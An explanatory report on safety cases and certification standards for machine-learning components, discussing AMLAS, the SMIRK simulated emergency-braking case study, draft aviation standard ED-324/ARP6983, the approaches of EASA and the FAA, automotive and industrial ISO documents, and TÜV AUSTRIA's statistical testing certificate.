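A car that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them in camera pictures. Its makers have no complete specification for this task, so they have to combine weaker evidence about the data, the training and the tests into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a way of doing this, developed at the University of York mainly for models that learn from labelled examples.

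AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In each stage, engineers produce documents and then fill in a template, or "pattern", for one part of the argument. A pattern divides a claim into narrower claims and ends each branch with a document that should support the claim above it. Assumptions and justifications appear beside the claims they affect, where a reviewer can challenge them.

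### From the vehicle to the data

In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the component must do for the vehicle. In the guidance's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement would apply equally to a detector without a neural network. The pattern assumes that an earlier hazard analysis of the whole car was right, so a hazard missed there must be found elsewhere in the car's safety case.

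In the second stage, the engineers translate this into requirements on the network. For a position to count as correct, the bounding box, which is the rectangle that the network draws around a person, may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The guidance's examples of performance requirements include detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Under its robustness requirements, the network must perform as required across the expected lighting conditions and whatever a person's pose.

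A figure like 0.93 needs a justification, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of AMLAS, uses stop signs to show where one could come from. It starts from how many signs a careful driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each one and the distance the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The paper combines this with limits on false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This score can hide a weakness in one of the three, so the developers still have to show that a network scoring 0.90 meets all three requirements.

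The third stage turns the network's requirements into requirements on the data:

- *Relevance*: the pictures come from a camera mounted where the car's own camera will be.
- *Completeness*: they cover all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps.
- *Accuracy*: labellers mark each pedestrian's position in the same way, even when something partly hides the person.
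- *Balance*: there are enough examples of each kind of pedestrian, such as children.

To assess completeness, the stop-sign example lists six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. This gives 1,728 combinations, although some cannot occur.

The developers receive "internal test data" and "development data", which they divide into training and validation sets. A separate team keeps the "verification data" hidden from them and looks for realistic conditions in which the network may fail. In the 2025 account, the verification data doesn't have to be balanced or complete and tends to over-represent difficult cases. That makes it better for finding faults but unsuitable for the test-set bounds described earlier.

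### Justifying the training

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee that a network will meet its safety requirements. The model-learning stage therefore adds a development log, in which the developers record and justify every key decision. They explain why they chose a type of model, how they set its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers), which software they used, and how these choices affect performance or robustness.

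In one entry, the developers might record that they set the detection threshold to keep false positives on the development data below a given number. In another, they might record that they stopped training once the loss had barely changed for ten rounds, to avoid overfitting. When several candidate networks meet the requirements, the developers have to explain their choice. One network may miss fewer pedestrians while another raises fewer false alarms, and which is better depends on what the car does with the output.

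The pattern for this stage starts from the claim that the development of the model was sufficient. It then makes four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The selected model meets the safety requirements on the internal test data | Test results, with a justification of why they are enough |
| The type of model is appropriate | Development log |
| Its parameters are appropriate | Development log |
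| The development process was appropriate | Development log |

Three of the four claims rest on the developers' account of what they did. A log can show that they had a reason for stopping early, but they would have to train the network with and without early stopping to show that it helped. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the developers also record how much performance improved during training, which is better evidence than a reason alone. Neither version of the pattern includes a claim about retraining with other random seeds, which EASA covers in LM-11.

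### Verification and deployment

In the verification stage, engineers independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, formal verification or both. In the deployment stage, engineers check whether the car still meets its own requirements with the network installed. They list the errors they expect from the network and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of pictures, and the car follows the majority result from several consecutive pictures. With five pictures and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. As with the landing system described earlier, errors with a shared cause would make the majority less reliable.

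Paterson and colleagues revised this stage so that engineers keep a log of deployment assumptions and check the actual hardware and software against it, for instance when the car's computer stores the weights less precisely. Engineers also monitor the network throughout its life.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) still presents the fullest public application of AMLAS. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that a group of Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. They published its code, data and safety case, and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

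When the radar detects an object and a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the latest camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power. The check for unfamiliar inputs is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for things like traffic cones. Borg and colleagues consider ghost braking especially hard for a driver to counteract. The check can only stop the car from braking, so it does not protect a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar.

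The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

All the pictures come from the simulator. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios that vary speed, direction and distance, 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios show basic shapes, such as cones and spheres. The team divided the data by figure, so no figure appears in more than one set. The development data contain three adults in ordinary or business clothes, and the verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Testing on new figures is much better than testing on new pictures of familiar ones, although every figure comes from the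 same simulator.

The detector is YOLOv5s, a ready-made design with about 7.5 million parameters. According to the development log, the team chose it for its balance of speed and accuracy, kept the default loss and optimiser, and trained it from scratch for ten passes through the data. They kept frames from the same video together when splitting the pictures into training and validation sets. The log records no repeated runs with other seeds and no reason for stopping after ten passes.

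The check for unfamiliar inputs uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild the training pictures, so a large difference between a picture and its rebuilt version suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004. When the autoencoder received the whole picture, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone, because the background obscured the difference the cone made. The team therefore gave it only the part inside the detector's box. They also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

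### What SMIRK's results support

Borg and colleagues report these results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

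The 93% limit comes from the example in the York guidance. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

On its own, the detector exceeds the limit on false positives. The team had chosen its confidence threshold to meet that limit on the validation pictures, but the later sets contained new shapes, and the detector classified many of them as people. (Some of the other false positives are real pedestrians whose boxes fit badly, and braking for them would be right.) The check rejected all the new shapes, but it also rejected pedestrians, which raised the number of pictures with a miss within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

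In the paper's breakdown by type of pedestrian, turning the check on raised misses from 74 to 87 for the woman, from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child and from 54 to 2,600 for the man. The only man in the verification data is the road worker, so he accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The autoencoder probably treated him as unfamiliar because it had been trained on three people, none in work clothes.

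All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If the road worker appears in about a third of the close-range pictures, as the child does, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them. This does not breach the 7% limit, which applies to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that the limits hold for them, but they do not make the same calculation for the road worker. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers children and partly hidden pedestrians but does not include the road worker.

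The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The requirement allows at most 1% of five-picture sequences to have more than one miss, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit, yet Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the road worker. SMIRK started braking as soon as the radar warned of a collision in every scenario, and it avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. The test still counted as a pass because the criterion was that SMIRK start braking. The network responded without delay, so the cause of the collision must be the short distance, the radar or the brakes.

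The evidence supports only the claim that, in this simulator and ODD, the detector usually recognises upright human figures it has not seen before. Any claim about real roads depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Borg and colleagues point out that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the scenes contained very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, which may have affected the system tests. In their earlier work, nearly identical scenarios sometimes produced considerably different results in different simulators.

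### Newer versions and applications

AMLAS needs larger changes for reinforcement learning, which may have no fixed data set. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties then apply largely to the simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the system the inputs it will receive in service (relevance). The training plan must make the system explore enough and revisit situations where necessary (balance).

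Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. They advise the developers to assume that the reward shows little beyond whether the vehicle is learning at all, so the developers also have to track progress with other measures.

A safety case has to remain open to revision after deployment, as a medical example shows. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical use. Deployment revealed that the system could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had missed. This led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for assuring AI ethics, likewise says that developers must keep updating an assurance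 case as data sets and performance change.

Military developers are also adapting the method. Murali, an engineer at the defence company Thales, aligned the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and proposed making it stricter as human supervision decreases (*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, conference talk, 2026).

Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. For larger driving models, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops separate argument patterns. In a vision-language-action (VLA) system, one model interprets images and text and also produces the driving commands. Combining these functions removes the boundary that made SMIRK's safety case manageable, since the model may have no separate pedestrian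 detector to test.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe instead. The usual example of this tendency is Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case.

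SMIRK's safety case shows how this can happen without any concealment. The published paper reports both the road worker's misses and the two different limits. But the argument only has to show that each requirement is met, and an average of 3.2% is within the limit of 7%. It doesn't require anyone to check which pedestrians make up the 3.2%.

One reply is independent review. Engineers from Infotiv, which took no part in developing SMIRK's network, led the verification and also concluded that the network met all the requirements. But the three authors who judged that the system had passed two of the final requirement-based tests worked for organisations that had developed the network. Independence in AMLAS mainly keeps verification data away from developers, so that they can't fit the network to the test. It does less to make verifiers question the argument. Publication helps more with that,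 because it lets outsiders recalculate the results.

Another remedy for confirmation bias is to write counter-arguments into the safety case. Safety engineers call a recorded reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and the team making the case has to answer it or accept the remaining risk. One defeater for SMIRK might be that the check for unfamiliar inputs may reject pedestrians whose clothes differ from those in the training data. To answer it, someone would have had to compare the misses for each pedestrian figure with the check on and off, and would have found the road worker. This seems the most direct remedy, though it works only for doubts that somebody thinks of.

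The people making a safety case can also state how confident they are in each claim. *E-LENS* adopts a definition of confidence as certainty that the case is correct and has an appropriate and effective structure. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The 95% would usually be a judgement by the people making the case. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in such arguments and propose extensions to conventional assurance, which they expect to close only part of the gap with conventional systems.

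### What a complete training record can show

If developers kept every picture and label, the code, the settings, the random seed and the reason for each decision, an outsider could repeat the training and check that it produces the same network, at least on the same kind of hardware. They could also find certain errors without running the network, such as neighbouring video frames split between the training and test sets, or a threshold that the developers adjusted after seeing the test results.

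A training record also helps to explain failures. SMIRK's records show that nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which suggests a likely reason the system missed the road worker, and a remedy. A careful reader of the records could have seen that he might be a problem, but only the tests could show that the check would reject him in about 2,500 pictures.

The training record cannot show what rule the network has learned. Borg and colleagues found that their detector could not tell pedestrians from basic shapes until they added pictures of cylinders to the development data. Before that, nearly everything that stood out from the road and fields was a pedestrian, so the network could do well by detecting any object at all. The log for that earlier network could have been complete, with sound reasons for every choice, and still not have revealed this shortcut.

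Networks trained the same way from different random seeds can behave differently, and the training log does not show how. The ten retinal networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would have had identical logs apart from their random starting values. Evidence in those logs that the type of model, its settings and the process were appropriate would apply to all ten networks, including the one that does worst on an unfamiliar camera. Only tests or proofs on the individual networks can distinguish between them.

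## Which of these methods have become standards

SMIRK's developers largely decided for themselves which evidence would count, whereas a standard settles some of those choices in advance. Aviation law specifies few methods. American regulations require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and manufacturers have to show that it does. They usually follow an industry standard that regulators accept as a means of compliance, as the FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for software. No standard for machine learning in aircraft has that status yet.

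### Seven years of work on ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE created in 2019 is writing one standard under two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The committee followed its gap analysis of April 2021 with a taxonomy in December 2024. SAE's first ballot on the standard closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA. EUROCAE then opened the standard to public comment from 1 August to mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026, and the committee hoped to publish the standard in June.

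It missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June, lists ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development. As of early December 2026, the standard has still not been published. The target of 31 December on EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page may only mean "this year", because the same page dates the gap analysis to 31 December 2020, four months before its release. A companion document with worked examples has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to the middle of 2027, so applicants may have the standard for some time before they get the committee's examples of how to use it.

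The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, up to assurance level C or the equivalent for air traffic systems. Applicants cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

### What the draft asks of data and training

The draft's central concept is the *machine-learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. For the taxiway camera, it would include the network and the software that resizes each picture.

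Existing standards apply above and below this unit. Engineers use ARP4754B, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety, to decide what the constituent must do and how rigorous its development must be. DO-178C still covers its code, and DO-254 its electronic hardware. The new standard fills the layer between, with five processes: requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation, and verification. ("Validation" here means checking that the requirements are right. It has nothing to do with the validation set.)

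de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, applied the seventh draft to two invented military systems. In one, a network finds the receiving aircraft in pictures from a tanker's refuelling cameras. A requirement about the weather passes down to the data like this:

- The system must work in clear and cloudy skies.
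- The constituent must work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons.
- Each of these four conditions must make up 25% of the training set, the validation set and two of the test sets.
- Each picture must carry a record of its lighting condition, which the developers assign from its average brightness.

An auditor can't trace a single weight to a requirement, but can trace the decision to have a quarter of the pictures show cloudy mornings back to the system requirements. Writing down the chain of requirements also makes its faults visible. The first requirement doesn't exclude night flights, but the second leaves them out. Average brightness may separate sun from cloud, but it can hardly distinguish a sunny morning from a sunny afternoon. A validation review should catch both problems.

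The equal quarters help with completeness but not with representativeness, so someone would have to reweight the test results. The draft's verification process covers both properties, along with the accuracy, timeliness and uniqueness of the data.

De Cacqueray and colleagues plan separate test sets for the model's generalisation, its robustness and the quality of its uncertainty estimates. They also write a model description that records the architecture, settings and mathematical operations so that other engineers can implement the network. They leave the required accuracy as a placeholder, "min_mAP", which a real applicant would have to fill in. The committee's slides also suggest that performance requirements come from the system, while the standard governs how developers meet them.

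The last group of processes covers moving the trained model to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot confirm that the implemented model still matches the trained one by checking each item separately. For example, one processor might resize the pictures while another runs the network. Each may meet its own requirements even though small differences in resizing change the network's answers, which engineers would discover only by testing the two together.

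### Two regulators with different habits

EASA wrote its objectives first and is trying them out on applications, while the FAA started from applications. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, but finds the guidance on software and hardware inadequate because of the traceability problem. It doubts that a single guideline prescribing one type of evidence for every application would be feasible or appropriate. Instead, companies agree on methods with the FAA project by project, in documents called issue papers, starting with low-risk functions.

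Collins Aerospace took its cruising-altitude network through this procedure. It first described the network and its ODD, the data and training procedure, and the test results, and then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations. The network does the work of a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave Collins a source of correct answers, as the tables did for ACAS X, so the case is a weak precedent for a network that has to recognise obstacles.

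Under the FAA's roadmap, a manufacturer may collect data in service and train a new version of a network, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update a network, and says that assurance methods should be proportionate to the revision. It treats systems that learn in service as a research topic.

The two regulators differ less in practice than this contrast suggests. EASA also handles early projects individually, through special conditions and "certification review items" based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Both regulators take part in the ED-324 committee, but they have different complaints about the draft. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, and insists that it keep covering air traffic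 management as well as aircraft.

The FAA objects to the emphasis on the development process over the evaluation of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements on six characteristics of the deployed model and show that it meets them:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the answers in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside the ODD, and outside it |
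| Expected error | The statistical error to expect in use |
| Level of confidence | How good the model's output is, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much a disturbed input changes the output |
| Data completeness | That the data cover the valid inputs |

The FAA has the stronger argument where networks produced by the same training process differ, because a review of that process cannot tell them apart. But an estimate of expected error is reliable only if the test pictures were independent and representative. To check this, an assessor needs the history of the data, which is process evidence. An applicant who satisfied one regulator would therefore have done much of the work required by the other.

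### A runway-sign classifier at level C

Some researchers have tried to do without a new standard. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system that reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera. They had already worked through the level D objectives for a version that only informs the pilots. The next version requires level C because it would warn the crew, or brake, if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance.

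Their workaround was to use two networks, each developed to level D, and a conventional monitor that compares them. This design is meant to keep a fault in one network from reaching the output, so the networks had to differ as much as possible. One is a YOLOv2 detector, written in MATLAB and trained on pictures from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector, written in Python by a different person and trained on pictures from the X-Plane simulator. The requirements also call for different hardware and separate verifiers, but the study tested the models without installing them on aircraft hardware.

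The monitor passes on an answer only if both networks report the same type of sign and the area their boxes share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to keep wrong answers below a given rate. When the networks disagree, the system marks its output as invalid, so the crew gets no warning even if one network has detected the sign correctly.

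The team examined 23 objectives that start to apply at level C. It met 14 directly. For four that call for testing the executable code, it tested the models instead. For the other five, which include tracing and structural coverage, it argued that the two-network architecture made up for what was missing. The architecture supports a claim that the system can be safe enough even though its networks remain untraceable.

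That claim depends on the networks making different mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues don't measure how often both are wrong in the same way. The two data sets come from different simulators, but they follow the same requirements and cover the same three airports and four times of day, which don't include night. A gap in those requirements would leave both networks untrained on the same conditions.

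The study's most reusable contribution is probably its tool for tracing data. Developers tag each picture with the requirements it satisfies, and the software counts the pictures for every requirement. The published table covers 552 pictures, but the requirements allow 1,296 combinations of airport, weather, time, distance, height and sideways position, so more than half the combinations must have no pictures. A reviewer can also see within a minute that 72 pictures seem to have no weather tag, because the counts for the four times of day add up to 552 but those for the four kinds of weather add up to only 480.

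It is unclear whether EASA would accept the argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not allow a lower assurance level just because a network is one part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues base their reduction on redundancy, which is a better reason, but an applicant would have to persuade the agency that the two networks are independent. At level A, where there is no agreed guidance, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores an argument from "overarching properties", which are general claims about a system used in place of a fixed list of activities.

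### Cars, industry and space

Carmakers' main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, is already published. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and recommends methods for each of four integrity levels, from A to D. (D is the strictest, the reverse of the order in aviation.) One method is back-to-back testing, in which engineers give two versions of a program the same inputs and compare the outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest using it to check a network on its target hardware against the trained model.

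A pedestrian detector can miss a child even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers hazards from this kind of inadequate performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, for components that contain AI. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data sets through a separate lifecycle, verify the result, and build an assurance argument. The approach resembles AMLAS, and developers must likewise justify their own numbers. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years.

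For industrial systems in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing functional-safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods have yet been identified for the third. Technical reports contain no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to supply them. Another specification, TS 42119-3, gives guidance on verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Both specifications were still drafts in 2025.

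Europe's space agencies and companies published a machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It advises on how to develop and verify reliable networks, but because it is a handbook, its advice is not binding. A project that wants to enforce the advice has to write it into its own requirements.

### A certificate based on random samples

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has gone further than the standards bodies in specifying how to test the finished model. It released its audit catalogue in 2021. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) described the certificate based on this catalogue as the only one then on sale that covered the quality of the final product as well as the development process.

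*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains the current version. The developer first writes a "stochastic application domain definition", which describes the intended use, the technical requirements on the inputs, and a procedure for drawing independent samples. The sampling procedure supplements an operational design domain (ODD) by specifying how often each condition should appear in the test. An average score has no clear meaning without these frequencies.

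Their example is a network that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, the network can score 80% while getting every red part wrong. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means it gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Either method can be legitimate, but the developer has to choose one and write it down before anyone can interpret the score. An average obscured the case of SMIRK's road worker in much the same way.

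The developer then sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks of the application, and the auditor tests whether the model exceeds them. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90%, and the model gets 94 of 100 samples right. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the model fails the test at the usual 5% significance level. If it gets 188 of 200 right, the score is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the model passes.

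Retraining complicates this test. If a developer's models are each correct exactly 90% of the time, and the developer submits 20 of them, each tested on a fresh sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that repeated testing raises the risk of a false conclusion, including for systems that developers keep updating. An auditor therefore needs to know how many versions came before the one under review.

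Much of the catalogue consists of ordinary checks on training, and the auditors report finding familiar mistakes. Some developers put frames from the same video in both the training and test data. Some simulated bad weather with image filters and never tested in real bad weather. Others looked mainly at cases where the model did well.

The method suits the paint inspector because someone can pick parts at random from the production line, but nobody can randomly sample images from all the taxiing an aircraft will do over the next 20 years. Schweighofer and colleagues also concede that people will read a written domain definition slightly differently, so they use a legal standard, the understanding of an "average informed user", to settle what it covers. That seems sensible for a commercial certificate, but it would be a loose basis for a failure rate of one in ten million.

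### The documents compared

| Document | Binding? | Activities or numerical thresholds? | Names accepted methods? | Covers retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | No | Activities | Mainly processes and types of evidence | Excludes learning in service; offline updates need new approval |
| EASA, Issue 02 | No | Activities; the applicant proposes thresholds | Yes, as anticipated means of compliance | Yes, as a change to an approved model |
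| FAA roadmap | No | Neither; it sets principles | No; agreed for each project | Yes; each version needs assurance |
| ISO 26262 | No | Activities, plus targets for random hardware failures | Yes, by integrity level | Only under general rules on changes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Activities | As guidance | Yes, as part of safety in operation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Neither; it classifies technology | As guidance | Discusses drift in the data |
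| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (draft in 2025) | No | Activities | As guidance | At most as guidance |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | No | Activities | As guidance | At most as guidance |
| TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue | No; voluntary certificate | Both; the developer sets thresholds | Yes, statistical tests | Partly, through monitoring and repeated tests |

A customer can make any document marked "No" in the second column binding by contract, and a regulator can make one hard to avoid by accepting it as a means of compliance. EASA's rulemaking may change the status of these documents in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains.

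The third column is more worrying, because no document in the table states what error rate a network may have. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticizes AI regulation in general for the same omission. It proposes that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of input disturbances, and that the developer then check statistically whether the network meets them. It demonstrates the procedure on an automatic braking system. This would stop developers from choosing their own pass marks, but a certificate based on disturbed versions of known inputs gives little evidence of how the network would handle a kind of pedestrian missing from the data. Aviation also needs new thresholds less than this criticism suggests, since engineers already work with permitted failure rates for aircraft systems but lack an accepted way to show that a network meets its share of them.

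### Fix the methods now, or wait?

Waiting for a common standard mostly hurts companies. Without one, an applicant may have to certify the same network twice, once for each regulator, and Bezzecchi and colleagues think the expense could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. The FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. Deciding case by case is also bad for safety, because it depends on what each project team knows. For example, a team that doesn't know near-identical video frames can end up on both sides of a data split won't think to prevent it.

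However, several of the methods are not ready to be standardised, as MLEAP found for both generalisation bounds and measures of completeness. A standard that required a particular bound would either exclude most useful networks or encourage applicants to produce numbers that nobody believes. Mistakes in a standard can also last a long time. DO-178B came out in 1992 and was not replaced until DO-178C in 2011. If EASA's flawed measure of variance under LM-08 had gone into a standard that lasted as long, applicants might have used it for two decades.

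When methods are immature, standards committees can prescribe activities without specifying the measurements. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025), summarising two earlier studies of practitioners, expect certification to rest mainly on the analysis of development processes, with formal verification in a supporting role. Their forecast is probably right, but such a policy is open to the FAA's objection, because a team can carry out every prescribed activity and still produce a network that fails at the next airport.

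Standards bodies would do better to adopt the methods one by one as they become ready, and some already are. A standard could require developers to keep related pictures on the same side of the data split, trace data sets to the ODD, report results for each important condition, calculate the size of the test set from the claim it has to support, and repeat the tests on the executable version. None of these requirements depends on unsettled theory, and violations of several of them account for many of the failures in hospitals and simulators. Bounds calculated before training and numerical completeness scores should stay optional until someone shows that they predict errors in service.

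The ED-324 committee has partly taken this approach by stopping at level C and leaving other kinds of learning for later. The limit reduces the damage a wrong method can do. It also means that approvals under the standard will provide experience only with functions whose failure is less than hazardous, and those functions seldom need the very low error rates that are hardest to demonstrate.
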